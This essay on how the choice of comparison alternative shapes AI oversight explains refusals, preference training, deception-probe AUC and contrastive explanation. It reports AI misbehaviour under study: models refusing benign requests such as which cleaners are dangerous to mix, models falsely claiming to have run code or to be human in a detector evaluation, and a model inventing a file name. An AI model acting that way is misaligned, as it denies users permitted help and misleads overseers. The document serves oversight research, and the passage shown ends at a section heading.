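# How the choice of comparison alternative shapes conclusions in AI oversight

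## Comparison alternatives in the oversight of AI systems

In AI oversight, a comparison alternative is whatever an overseer compares a model's behavior with in order to explain, reward or flag it. The behavior is called the target. When a researcher reports that a model refuses too often, the targets are its refusals, and the alternative is usually the answer it could have given instead.

Most of the systems discussed here are language models, which take in one text (the prompt) and produce another (the response). The prompt may be a single question from a user, but it can also include a long conversation, documents, and standing instructions from the company that runs the product (the system prompt). Overseers want to know how the model behaves and to change what they find unacceptable. To do this, they explain why the model responded as it did. They also reward behavior in training, so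 that the model gives more responses of one kind and fewer of another. Finally, they flag responses that ought to worry someone, either while people are using the model (monitoring) or in tests (evaluation).

Researchers often use the word "oversight" more narrowly. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about its own conduct, treats oversight as only flagging, the detection of unwanted behavior. Definitions of "scalable oversight" focus more on training. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described using limited human oversight effectively to align a model's training, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) described supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. In all these activities, the overseer needs both a target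 and an alternative but tends to discuss only the target.

Part of what people report as a fact about a model may be a fact about the pair they compared. Researchers can test this by keeping the target fixed, changing the alternative, and checking whether the conclusion changes. If the conclusion stays the same with every reasonable alternative, it is probably about the model.

### One refusal and four alternatives

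Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The model replies that it can't help with combining chemicals because someone could get hurt, and suggests reading the labels.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, gives the example of 1,000 different users asking which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most of them are probably curious or worried about safety, the information is freely available, and the few who mean harm gain little from it. The document therefore concludes that it is probably fine to tell people what not to combine and why.

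An overseer who compares the refusal with a full answer of that kind is asking whether the model should have withheld the information at all. By Anthropic's reasoning, it should not have, because someone who only wanted to clean a bathroom safely leaves without knowing how. The same document also warns against treating an unhelpful reply as automatically safe.

An overseer could also compare the model's response with a partial answer that warns the user never to combine bleach with other cleaners and to leave the room if they smell fumes, but gives no further chemistry. An overseer who chooses this alternative accepts that some caution is appropriate and is asking whether the model needed to hold back so much. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a version of this question in *Let Them Down Easy!*, in which 480 people rated 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. The replies were direct refusals,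 explained refusals, redirections, partial compliance or full compliance. Partial compliance, meaning general information without actionable detail, cut negative perceptions by more than half relative to flat refusal. Participants liked full compliance even more, including when the scenario gave them a malicious motive. The same raters' judgments therefore favor partial compliance when the alternative is refusal, but not when it is a full answer.

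The partial replies in that study were deliberately vague and never admitted to leaving anything out. Anthropic lists giving a watered-down answer without telling the user why among the faults it wants its models to avoid. The participants did not rate partial answers that openly tell the user they are incomplete, and it is hard to guess how they would have rated them.

The original reply looks rather considerate beside a curter refusal such as "I can't help with that," since it gives a reason and points the user somewhere. Both replies refuse, so the comparison tests only the manner of refusal, not the decision to refuse. An overseer who saw only this pair would record the refusal about the cleaners as a success. The pairing is realistic because curt refusals are common. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found that 90% were explicit and that only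 3% on average opened with a softening explanation. In *XSTest* (2023), an early test suite for excessive caution, nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals consisted of one stock sentence.

The last alternative is the same model's reply to a harmless request with similar wording, such as "Which laundry colors are dangerous to mix?" This comparison can help show what triggered the refusal. If the model also declines the laundry question, it is probably reacting to the phrase "dangerous to mix." If it answers, the phrase alone was not enough to trigger the refusal. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) presents a benchmark of 580 prompts built around such cases. Many contain words that sound risky but have a clearly safe intent. The comparison does not address whether the model should have refused the question about cleaners.

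### Where the alternative sits

The laundry question is an alternative input. The overseer changes the prompt but keeps the same model to see what happens to the response. The full answer, the partial answer and the curt refusal are alternative outputs, which the overseer compares as responses to the same prompt.

An overseer can also give the same prompts to another model, or to the same model under another policy, and compare the responses. A policy here is a rule for responding to everyone who might send a given prompt. Anthropic's exercise with the 1,000 users is a way to compare policies. Anthropic adds that some tasks are so dangerous that a model should decline them even if only one user in a million would misuse the help.

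Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, handled harmful requests worse than the earlier Claude Opus 5 when the models were tested alone, but better when they were tested with the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer app. For Fable 5.1's *System Card* (2026), the company sent several of its models clearly harmful requests and measured the share of responses that did not facilitate the harm. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored 94.67%, the lowest of the five models tested, and Opus 5 scored 96.34%. With the app's system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored 99.53% and Opus 5 scored 98.54%.

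A second table in the card covers benign requests on sensitive subjects, of which Fable 5.1 refused none without a system prompt and Opus 5 refused 0.09%. Publishing the first table without the second would be unwise, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful requests. *Beyond Over-Refusal* studies safe prompts, on which a model that answered everything would look ideal. It therefore includes unsafe prompts, solely for comparison, to check that the tested models function properly.

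### Explaining, rewarding and flagging

Explaining a behavior means explaining why it occurs in one case rather than another. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated why the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a small piece of code that defined a function with two parameters named "max" and "min." The model got the function's range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b." They concluded that the original names had misled the model. This explains well why the error occurs with these names rather than with neutral ones. It doesn't explain why Gemma makes the mistake where some other model would not, which would require comparing the two models.

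The alternative in a why-question is called the foil, and people often leave it unstated. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a method for explaining the scores that models give to responses, uses a grading rule that takes marks off an explanation if it cites a property the foil shares. By the same rule, "The request was about chemicals" may explain why the model refused the question about cleaners and answered the one about laundry, but it can't explain why the model refused rather than giving a partial answer, since the request was about chemicals either way.

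In training, the usual form of comparison is the preference pair, two responses to the same prompt. A person or another model marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers rely on these judgements because, as *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes, people find it easier to recognise a desirable output on complex language tasks than to write one. Developers use many preference pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then adjust the language model toward responses that score well. What the model can learn from a pair depends on both responses. If the polite refusal to the question about cleaners is chosen over the curt refusal, the model learns about tone, whereas if a full answer is chosen over the polite refusal, it learns to answer.

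It might seem that scoring one response at a time would get rid of the alternative. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward of this sort that OpenAI used in training GPT-5. Each response receives a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose that, in the cleaners example, a flat refusal is perfectly safe but nearly useless, so *h* = 0.1, *s* = 1 and *r* = 0.1. A refusal that explains itself and suggests somewhere else to look might have *h* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.5. A full answer might have *h* = 0.9. If the safety policy permits it, *s* = 1 and the reward is 0.9. If the policy counts it as a definite violation, *s* = 0 and the reward is 0, however helpful the answer is. The explained refusal earns 0.5 in either case, and that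 score can be calculated without considering any alternative. But whether training should push the model toward the explained refusal or away from it depends on what else the model could have produced and how that would have scored.

Flagging depends on the alternative in a less obvious way, through the statistics. Some detectors use only the text of a conversation, while others use the model's activations, which are the lists of numbers a language model computes at each layer and word position as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels, such as "honest" and "deceptive", so that it can score new ones.

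Researchers commonly grade both kinds of detector by AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that the detector scores a random positive case, such as a lie, higher than a random negative case, such as an honest statement. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a detector scores two lies at 0.8 and 0.6, and two honest statements at 0.7 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in three of the four pairings of a lie with an honest statement, so the AUC is 0.75. If a blander honest statement that scores 0.1 replaces the one that scored 0.7, the AUC rises to 1, though neither the detector nor the lies have changed.

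What an AUC means depends on where the negatives came from. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports a mean AUC of 0.907 across five evaluations for its self-reporting method, against 0.828 for an outside model that reads the transcript. In one of the five, the positives are responses in which the model falsely claims to have run some code or to be human, and the negatives are responses to related prompts in which the deception did not occur. This is a fairly demanding comparison. Negatives from unrelated small talk would probably have been easier to tell apart from the positives, so a high AUC would have meant less.

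Overseers can also measure oversight itself this way. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) score a method of giving feedback to AI systems by how effectively it gives truth-telling an advantage over deception, so the measure's definition includes the alternative, deception.

### Confounds

A confound is a second difference between the target and the alternative that could equally produce the observed result. Someone who gives up evening coffee and buys a new mattress in the same week, and then sleeps better, can't tell which change improved their sleep. Measuring sleep more carefully won't help, because both changes happened between the week before and the week after.

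The questions about cleaners and laundry have this problem. Only the first involves a real hazard, but the two also differ in topic. An overseer who sees the model refuse the first and answer the second may conclude that it recognizes danger, when it may only be reacting to the word "cleaners." A useful additional check would be to ask which household cleaners are *safe* to mix, which keeps the products but removes the alarming word.

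Even in published examples, the prompts being compared can differ in more than one way. Yuan and colleagues show that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fully answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material and flatly refused another version of it. They describe the two prompts as asking for the same information and attribute the difference to the intent that each prompt implies. They may well be right, but the prompt that o3 answered also reads like an engineering exercise and specifies quantities and a wiring layout, while the one it refused is looser and more conversational. A reader can't rule out from this one pair that the technical register contributed to the difference.

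The same researchers were more careful with their main comparison, between a model trained to refuse and a model trained to give the most helpful response that safety allows. Their production models, o3 and GPT-5, differ in this training but also in architecture, training data and general capability. So they trained a second pair meant to differ only in safety training, and found broadly similar patterns in both pairs. Karvonen and colleagues face a similar problem with prompts, because one edit can change several things at once, and they filter such edits out of their evaluation set. Rules for choosing alternatives exist largely to exclude these extra differences, but they can make comparisons less realistic. Yuan and colleagues note that their production pair is messier than their second pair but closer to what people actually use.

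## The unstated alternative in a why-question

When someone asks a why-question without stating the alternative they have in mind, whoever answers has to guess it. A wrong guess can lead to an answer that is true but doesn't address what the person wanted to know.

The standard example is the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said he robbed banks because "that's where the money is." Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, credits the philosopher Alan Garfinkel with using the story in philosophy in 1981. Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but his questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing at all. Sutton's reply would have been a good answer if another robber had asked the question, even though the wording and the facts about Sutton would have been the same.

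### Contrast classes and causal differences

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, calls the missing part of a why-question its contrast class, the set containing what happened and the alternatives to it. If someone asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" and stresses "apple," they want to know why Adam chose that rather than some other fruit in the garden, and "because he was hungry" doesn't tell them. Hunger is a good answer if they stress "eat," since the alternative might then be handing the apple back to Eve untouched. The full form of the question is therefore "Why P, in contrast to the other members of X?", where P is what happened and X is the contrast class. Speakers leave X out when they think the context makes it obvious.

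With some contrast classes, a why-question has no answer. Suppose a mother asks why her eldest son, alone among her sons, has paresis, a disease that some people with untreated syphilis develop. His untreated syphilis answers her question because his brothers presumably did not have it. If someone asks why the same man has paresis just after a conversation about his country club, where every member has a history of untreated syphilis, there is no useful answer, though the medical facts are the same. Van Fraassen argues that even an omniscient being would have nothing to explain until it took an interest in a particular contrast.

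He also admits that it is hard to say what makes an answer favor P over the alternatives. Bengt Hannson, whose unpublished 1974 work he credits with the basic idea, had proposed testing whether P is more probable, given the answer, than the average member of the contrast class. But people who take vitamin C for a cold nearly always recover, so "because she took vitamin C" would pass Hannson's test as an explanation of a recovery even if vitamin C did nothing.

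Peter Lipton's solution was the difference condition, which Miller quotes from a 1990 paper. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P together with "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q", where not-Q is the fact that Q didn't happen. Suppose Smith has paresis and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains this difference if Jones never had syphilis. If Jones had it too, the explanation fails, even though syphilis is still a cause of Smith's paresis.

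Lipton points out in *Making a Difference* that explaining why one thing happened rather than another closely resembles a controlled experiment, in which a researcher compares a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it does not, and looks for what differs. He applies this kind of comparison to a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years. The government's failure to stock food may explain why it struck India rather than other countries that had the same drought. Both caused the famine, but which one explains it depends on the alternative chosen for comparison.

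David Lewis had suggested a similar condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, he held, one should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. For example, he explained that he went to Monash University rather than Oxford because Monash had invited him. Lipton objects that Oxford might have invited him too. In that case, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would not explain why he chose Monash. It would fail the difference condition because the corresponding event, an invitation from Oxford, would also have happened.

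Lipton concedes that he has no principled definition of a "corresponding" event in the difference condition. Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, for example, but that absence is irrelevant. He also notes that real cases seldom contain only one causal difference, so confounds are a problem here too.

So far only the effect has had an alternative. Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2005 that the cause needs one too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* gives his version of a causal claim as "c rather than c* causes e rather than e*." Suppose a programmer asks a model how to kill a computer process, and the model refuses. Whether the word "kill" caused the refusal depends on the word it is compared with. If the model would have answered when asked how to "stop" the process, then "kill" rather than "stop" caused it to refuse rather than answer. If it would also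 have refused when asked how to "murder" the process, then "kill" rather than "murder" made no difference.

*Causation and contrast classes* (Northcott, 2008) argues that a claim of this kind is well defined only if all of the alternatives to the cause would have led to the other outcome, or none of them would. On that view, someone who blames the word "kill" and has both "stop" and "murder" in mind as replacements hasn't yet made a definite claim. *Contrastive Causation* (2015), a set of slides for a talk, is more skeptical, arguing that contrasts solve most of the puzzles about causation only with an account of which contrasts are admissible, that the context of a claim determines this, and that the contrasts become redundant once the context is clear. That may be right about conversations, but an overseer who writes up a finding for strangers can't rely on a shared context, and can easily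 supply one by stating the contrast.

### One refusal, two foils

Suppose a locked-out tenant asks a model how to open the front door without the key, and the model refuses in one sentence. The company that runs the product has put a rule in the system prompt against explaining how to get past a lock. During training, human graders also preferred brief refusals to longer ones that offered other help.

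Two overseers might both type "Why did the model refuse?" and mean different questions. One might be asking why it refused rather than give instructions, which the rule explains. The other might be asking why it refused rather than suggest a locksmith. The rule can't explain that, since recommending a locksmith would have been consistent with it, but the graders' preference can. The first overseer would think about relaxing the rule, while the second would leave it alone and change the training.

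Lipton gives a similar example about repairs, in which his car is belching black smoke and he wants to know why. A complete list of causes would be of little use to him, because many of them also keep the car running, and removing one might stop the engine. He does better to ask why the car is smoking rather than running normally. A complete account of the refusal would likewise include the model's ability to understand English and its general tendency to follow system prompts. Removing either one might have kept the model from refusing the tenant, but nobody would want to fix the problem that way.

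People with different jobs also hold different things fixed. Van Fraassen borrows an example in which a physician attributes a death on the road to haemorrhage, a lawyer to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake, and a town planner to tall shrubs at the turning. The planner takes the brakes as given and says the crash needn't have happened if the driver could have seen round the corner. The carriage-builder takes the shrubs as given. Van Fraassen argues that nobody can do both at once, so these answers don't simply add up to a bigger one. In the locked-out tenant's case, an engineer who blames the rule takes the training as given, and a colleague who blames the training does the reverse.

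### Foils that happened and foils that didn't

In the two questions about the tenant, the foil never happened, since the model neither gave instructions nor suggested a locksmith. Miller calls questions of this kind counterfactual (why P rather than a hypothetical Q?). In what he calls bi-factual questions, both things happened, but in different situations (why P here but Q there?). For example, an overseer might ask why the model refused this tenant but helped another one yesterday, or why the new version of a model refuses a request that the old version answered.

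Miller uses structural causal models to define a correct answer precisely. Such a model is a set of variables with rules that determine each variable's value from the values of others. To find out what would have happened otherwise, one overrides a variable's value and uses the rules to work out the rest. His example is an imaginary program that classifies pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies by five features. Bees and flies both have six legs, five eyes and compound eyes, but a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings.

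For a counterfactual question with fact φ and foil ψ, the answer is a pair,

⟨*X* = *x*, *X* = *y*⟩

where *X* is one or more variables, *x* their actual values and *y* the values they would have had in some possible situation that produced the foil. The actual values must be part of a cause of φ, and the hypothetical values part of a cause of ψ. The foil must be false in the actual situation. No variable may have the same value on both sides, which is Lipton's difference condition in formal dress. Finally, *X* must include as many variables as meet the other conditions.

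Miller explains why the program labeled a picture "bee" rather than "fly." The same method works for the other two alternatives.

| Why "bee" rather than … | Differences that explain it |
|---|---|
| fly | has a stinger; 4 wings, not 2 |
| beetle | has a stinger; 5 eyes, not 2; 4 wings, not 2 |
| spider | has a stinger; 6 legs, not 8; 5 eyes, not 8; compound eyes; 4 wings, not 0 |

The six legs are a cause of the label "bee" in every row, since the program would not have given that label to anything with seven legs, but they explain the label only when the alternative is a spider.

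Miller assumes that whoever gives the explanation knows the rules completely. A table lists the insect program's rules, but nobody has such a table for a large language model. His definition is therefore a standard that an explanation of a refusal should meet, and finding the explanation requires another method.

Bi-factual questions are often easier to investigate because there are two real cases to compare. Miller cites a study in which some clinicians using an AI system for diagnosis in intensive care wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. He also includes questions about why two cases came out the same when the questioner expected them to differ. As of 2021, he knew of no work in explainable AI that addressed bi-factual questions.

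Lipton thinks the actual case used for comparison usually stands in for a hypothetical one. The ideal experiment on Smith would compare him with himself in a world where he never got paresis. Since nobody can do that, researchers compare him with Jones instead. This has the advantage of holding fixed everything Smith and Jones have in common, including things nobody has noticed. Overseers of language models can get closer to the ideal experiment than a doctor can, because they can run the same model again with one phrase of the prompt changed. Tests that check explanations by editing the prompt depend on this.

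### Do explanations need a foil?

Some philosophers think that foils are dispensable. Temple argued in 1988 that "Why P rather than Q?" is only another way of asking "Why P and not Q?", an ordinary question about a slightly longer fact. Gijsbers's *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (2018) sets out Lipton's reply. Lipton went to see the play *Jumpers* one evening when *Candide* was also on. His taste for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he saw *Jumpers* at all, because it doesn't explain why he went out. If someone can answer the contrastive question but not the plain one, the contrastive answer can't contain the plain answer. Gijsbers adds the example of a man who keeps sticking a knife into his hand and says that putting the hand in a fire would hurt more. This may explain why he chose the knife over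 the fire, but it hardly explains why he is stabbing himself.

Temple's side can reply, using an idea Gijsbers takes from Christopher Hitchcock, that "Why *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*?" could mean "Why *Jumpers*, given that it was one or the other?" This is a plain why-question with an added assumption that makes it easier to answer. Gijsbers accepts this reading, but it means treating contrastive explanations as fragments of a full explanation.

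Another objection is that people sometimes ask why without any foil in mind. Someone who sees copper burn with a green flame might ask why there is a green flame, without contrasting green with another color or the flame with some other green object. A defender of foils can reply that the alternative is there not being a green flame, but David-Hillel Ruben called that sort of phrase "a tedious pleonasm," and the reply does look like an attempt to rescue the theory.

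Gijsbers accepts that the question makes sense without a foil, but thinks it is a request for everything that made a difference to the flame. Nobody could meet that request. Even a sufficient cause can be a useless answer. Suppose someone sees a colleague fall past their third-floor office window, and is told that he was falling past the fifth floor a second earlier and nothing was there to stop him. This explanation is true but leaves them about as puzzled as before, because they wanted to know why he was outside the building rather than inside.

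Gijsbers notes that this contrast also has endlessly many causes, so specifying a foil shortens the list without making it complete. He concludes that the two camps disagree mainly about how to use the word "explanation." *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation? (2020)* takes up another form of the argument, criticizing the view that the truth of an explanatory statement depends on a contrast set by the context.

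An overseer probably doesn't need to settle the dispute. On either view, an explanation of a refusal that is short enough to read leaves out nearly all of the causes, so whoever gives it has to choose which to mention. Stating the foil gives them a basis for choosing.

### Guessing what the questioner meant

*Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) tested three possible explanations of how listeners work out the foil when the questioner doesn't state it. The study had 200 participants in the United States and used 15 short vignettes, each with three possible foils. In one set, Sally opens a window, and someone asks why. About a quarter of the participants chose what the questioner meant, for example why Sally opened the window rather than doing something else.

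The other three groups did not have to interpret a why-question. One read each vignette without its outcome and chose what could happen next (prior expectation). The second learned the outcome and chose the alternative closest to it (closeness). The third also learned the outcome, but chose what could have happened instead (hindsight expectation). The researchers then checked which group's choices best matched the foils picked by the participants who had interpreted the why-questions.

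Across the 45 options, hindsight expectation correlated most strongly with the chosen foils, at 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. The correlation was 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for prior expectation.

One version of the window story shows most clearly how expectations differ before and after the event. In it, Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work but opening the window would do little. Before anything happens, a reader might expect Frank to act. Once the reader learns that Sally opened the window, it seems more natural to wonder why she didn't turn on the air conditioning.

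The ranking is fairly convincing for these vignettes, but the explanation for it is less certain. Prior and hindsight expectations were closely correlated, at 0.86. Asking "What could have happened instead?" is also close to asking for the foil directly, so the similarity of the two tasks may explain some of the match. People also chose from three ready-made options, whereas in conversation they would have to think of the foil themselves.

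Besch and Gerstenberg then gave the same tasks to four language models, drawing 50 answers per question from each model. The table shows how often each model's most common foil matched the most common human one, and what share of the variation in its foil choices was explained by its own hindsight judgments. For the human participants, that share was 0.67.

| Model | Matches with the human majority (of 15) | Variation explained by hindsight |
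|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 0.37 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 0.03 |

With three options per vignette, random choice would match the human majority about five times in 15, so the smallest models did little or no better than guessing. Llama picked the same foil as the human majority fairly often, but its judgments of what could have happened instead were much less closely related to its choice of foil than people's were. The same was true of GPT-5.2. In a second analysis, none of the three kinds of judgment predicted any model's choices better than treating all three options as equally likely.

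These older models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Newer models that can think before answering may well do better. Still, Llama disagreed with most people on three of the 15 vignettes and GPT-5.2 on five, and those vignettes were simple stories about everyday actions.

### Asking a model to explain itself

When an overseer asks a model "Why did you refuse?", the model, like Sutton, has to guess which alternative the questioner has in mind. Suppose the overseer is wondering why it didn't suggest a locksmith, and the model replies that its instructions rule out advice on getting past locks. The overseer may think the model is being evasive, when it has only guessed the wrong foil. Worse, the overseer may accept the reply as an answer to the question they meant and conclude that the rule also prevented the model from suggesting a locksmith.

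Besch and Gerstenberg recommend stating the alternative, or foil, when asking chatbots why-questions. They also suggest, but did not test, that people giving explanations may favor foils for which they have a coherent explanation. If models do this too, a why-question without a stated foil would tend to elicit the explanation that is easiest to give, which for a refusal is often a rule.

A stated foil can be a bad one. If the overseer asks why the model didn't look up the tenant's address, and the model had no way to look anything up, there is no interesting difference to find. Miller suggests that the right response to an impossible foil is to say that it was impossible. An overseer should want that answer, not an invented reason for a choice the model never had. Stating the foil makes clear which claim the overseer has to check, but it doesn't make the model's account of its own behavior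 any more accurate.

### Explanations built around a likely mistake

An AI system that explains its advice can also guess the foil by predicting what the person would have chosen without help. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tried this with 628 people, who chose the best of seven exercises for a series of fictional characters. One character, a 62-year-old retiree, wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, and the AI recommended pilates. A one-sided explanation listed everything in favor of pilates, including that it suits her fitness level and her liking for indoor group activities. In a contrastive explanation, the AI said that many people would choose resistance training, then focused on the relevant difference, that pilates does more for flexibility.

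The researchers predicted the popular choice with a simple statistical model trained on other people's unaided answers. Some participants got an explanation with this predicted foil, and others got one with a foil picked at random. Another group answered first, and the system used each person's own answer as the foil. The remaining participants got either one-sided explanations or no AI help. Everyone took a short test without AI before and after the main task so the researchers could measure learning.

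| Type of help | Correct answers on the later test, adjusted for the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Predicted foil | 47% |
| Participant's own answer as foil | 43% |
| Random foil | 41% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| No AI | 32% |

People learned significantly more from explanations with a predicted foil than from one-sided explanations. The evidence that the foil has to be a good one is weaker, since the difference between predicted and random foils was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues suspect this is partly because even a random exercise usually suited the character in some way. Surprisingly, explanations that used the participant's actual answer did not significantly beat one-sided ones. Participants who saw their own answer used this way also reported feeling less competent and less free in their choices than those who saw a predicted foil before deciding.

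The study covered a single task over a short period, with online workers instead of experts, and it measured how much people learned about exercise. An overseer may care more about whether people notice when the AI is wrong, and the predicted foil didn't help with that. The AI was designed to give a wrong recommendation in a little over a quarter of cases, and participants followed those recommendations 58% of the time, whether the explanation was one-sided or had a predicted foil.

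The design of the foils may be partly responsible. Whenever the AI recommended the wrong exercise, the foil was an even worse choice. A participant could correctly conclude that the AI's suggestion was the better of the two and still get the answer wrong, because the best exercise was not in the explanation.

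## Explaining behavior by editing the prompt or the response

Once overseers state a foil, they know what an explanation has to account for, but they still have to find the difference that accounts for it. Nobody has the complete rules that Miller's definition assumes, so overseers have to experiment. They can compare the word a model wrote with another it might have written, or edit a text and run the model again.

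### Scoring one word against another

A language model writes its response one token at a time, where a token is usually a word or part of a word. At each step it scores every token it could write next, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to appear. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses these scores to explain why a model wrote one token rather than another.

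In the simplest of their three methods, they erase one word of the input and measure how far the score of the target word falls. They do the same for the foil and subtract the second fall from the first:

*S*(*i*) = [*q*(*t* | *x*) − *q*(*t* | *x* without *i*)] − [*q*(*f* | *x*) − *q*(*f* | *x* without *i*)]

Here *x* is the input, *i* the erased word, *t* the target word, *f* the foil and *q* the model's score. The other two methods avoid running the model once per erased word by using its gradients, which measure how sensitive a score is to tiny changes in each input word.

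The main example uses GPT-2, an early language model, which continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking." Methods without a foil, meaning an alternative word for comparison, usually pick out "from" as the most important word. That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing," but "crying" and "walking" would fit just as well. The explanation picks out "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking," because "stop" makes a verb with bad associations more likely.

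Anything that supports "barking" and "crying" equally cancels out, much as Lipton's difference condition requires. In an invented example, erasing "from" lowers the score of "barking" from 8 to 2 and the score of "crying" from 6 to 0. Both fall by 6, so "from" gets a score of 0. Erasing "dog" lowers "barking" from 8 to 5 but leaves "crying" at 6, so "dog" gets a score of 3.

Yin and Neubig checked the method on sentences in which grammar determines the right word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves," the word "teenagers" rules out "herself," so a good explanation should rank "teenagers" highly. Adding a foil generally improved the ranking. On the model GPT-Neo, the erasure method's average score rose from 0.64 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that it always ranked the deciding word first. When GPT-2 had given the ungrammatical word a higher probability, though, it was unclear whether the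 foil helped.

The method is hard to apply to a refusal because it uses a single word as the foil. A refusal and a helpful answer might both begin with "I," and the decision an overseer cares about may not depend on any one word. The method also requires the model's internal scores, which companies often don't share.

### Searching for an edit that changes the response

*CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) avoids both problems by editing the prompt and comparing whole responses. The method is black-box, meaning it requires only sending prompts to the model and reading its responses.

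CELL divides the prompt into words or short phrases, blanks some of them out and has a second language model fill the gaps. It sends each altered prompt to the model under study and scores the new response against the original one. The simple version changes one phrase, keeps the change with the highest score, and moves on to the remaining phrases until the score passes a threshold. A second version limits the number of calls to the model, since an exhaustive search through a long document would be expensive. In both cases the aim is

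minimize *f*(*x*₀, *x*) subject to *g*(*x*₀, *y*₀, *y*) ≥ δ

where *x*₀ and *y*₀ are the original prompt and response, *x* and *y* are the edited prompt and its response, *f* measures how much the prompt changed, *g* is the contrast score and δ the threshold.

The foil enters through *g*, which the user has to supply. One version of *g* measures how strongly the new response contradicts the old one, and another how much less helpful it is. A third rewards any difference in wording, provided the prompts stay similar. The same response can therefore have several explanations, depending on which kind of difference the user asked for.

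In one example, someone asks a Llama model about the worst part of its job. When CELL changes "worst" to "most important," the model gives an informative answer. Luss and colleagues attribute the difference to guardrails (training or rules that restrict what a model will discuss). They may be right, but the edit also changed the question. Trying "hardest" as well would better test whether negative wording triggers the guardrail.

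Any search for an edit that changes a model's behavior can stop at the first success, before anyone has found out which aspect of the edit mattered. The change may also be due to chance, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) asks what in a prompt causes outputs with a particular characteristic, and argues that methods built for classifiers can't simply be applied to generative systems.

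### Investigating unexpected behavior

CELL explains a response that someone has already decided to investigate. CHIVE, the pipeline Karvonen and colleagues used in August 2026 to study the misleading parameter names, also finds the behavior to explain. It first runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.

In the screening step, an investigator model (usually Claude Opus 4.6) reads the responses and looks for something unexpected that happens at least 30% of the time. It then writes a yes/no question that defines the behavior. In the parameter-name example, the question was roughly whether the response treats "max" as the top of the function's range. The question stays the same for the rest of the investigation, so the investigator can't redefine the behavior to fit a hypothesis.

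An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt and collects a new batch of responses. Another model answers the fixed question for every response. The agent tests rival explanations as well as the one it favors. A separate judge then scores how well the experiments support the explanation. An investigation costs roughly one or two dollars.

The parameter case shows why a single edit isn't enough to explain an error. Gemma's response said that the call randomNum(10, 2) returned values from 2 to 9, when it actually returns values from 2 to 11. Renaming the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" nearly eliminated the error, but didn't show whether those two names caused it or any meaningful names would have. When the agent tried other names, "upper" and "lower" also produced the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it, so the error seems to come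 from names that suggest a range.

One model invented a file name when it called a tool. The system prompt had told it to reply with "NO other text," and without that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. An overseer who saw only the invented name would probably have blamed dishonesty. The change in behavior suggests that the rule was at least partly to blame, because it left the model no permitted way to report the problem.

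Karvonen and colleagues also turned the experiments into a test. Each item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if the change was at most 15. They leave out edits in between, so random variation should rarely decide the label. The false claims come from hypotheses that the agent chose to test, so they are hard to dismiss at a glance.

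A language model that doesn't know the result compares the two prompts and filters out confounded edits, which contain extra differences such as an accidental change elsewhere in a long prompt. About 90% of the claims pass. A second filter removes claims with vague causes, and a third removes claims whose effects don't recur when another agent makes the same edit in its own words. For Gemma, these filters and a step that balanced true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294. The filtering makes the test cleaner, but the behavior left in it is easier to explain than model behavior in general. The main result was the same without the filters.

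### Predicting what an edit will do

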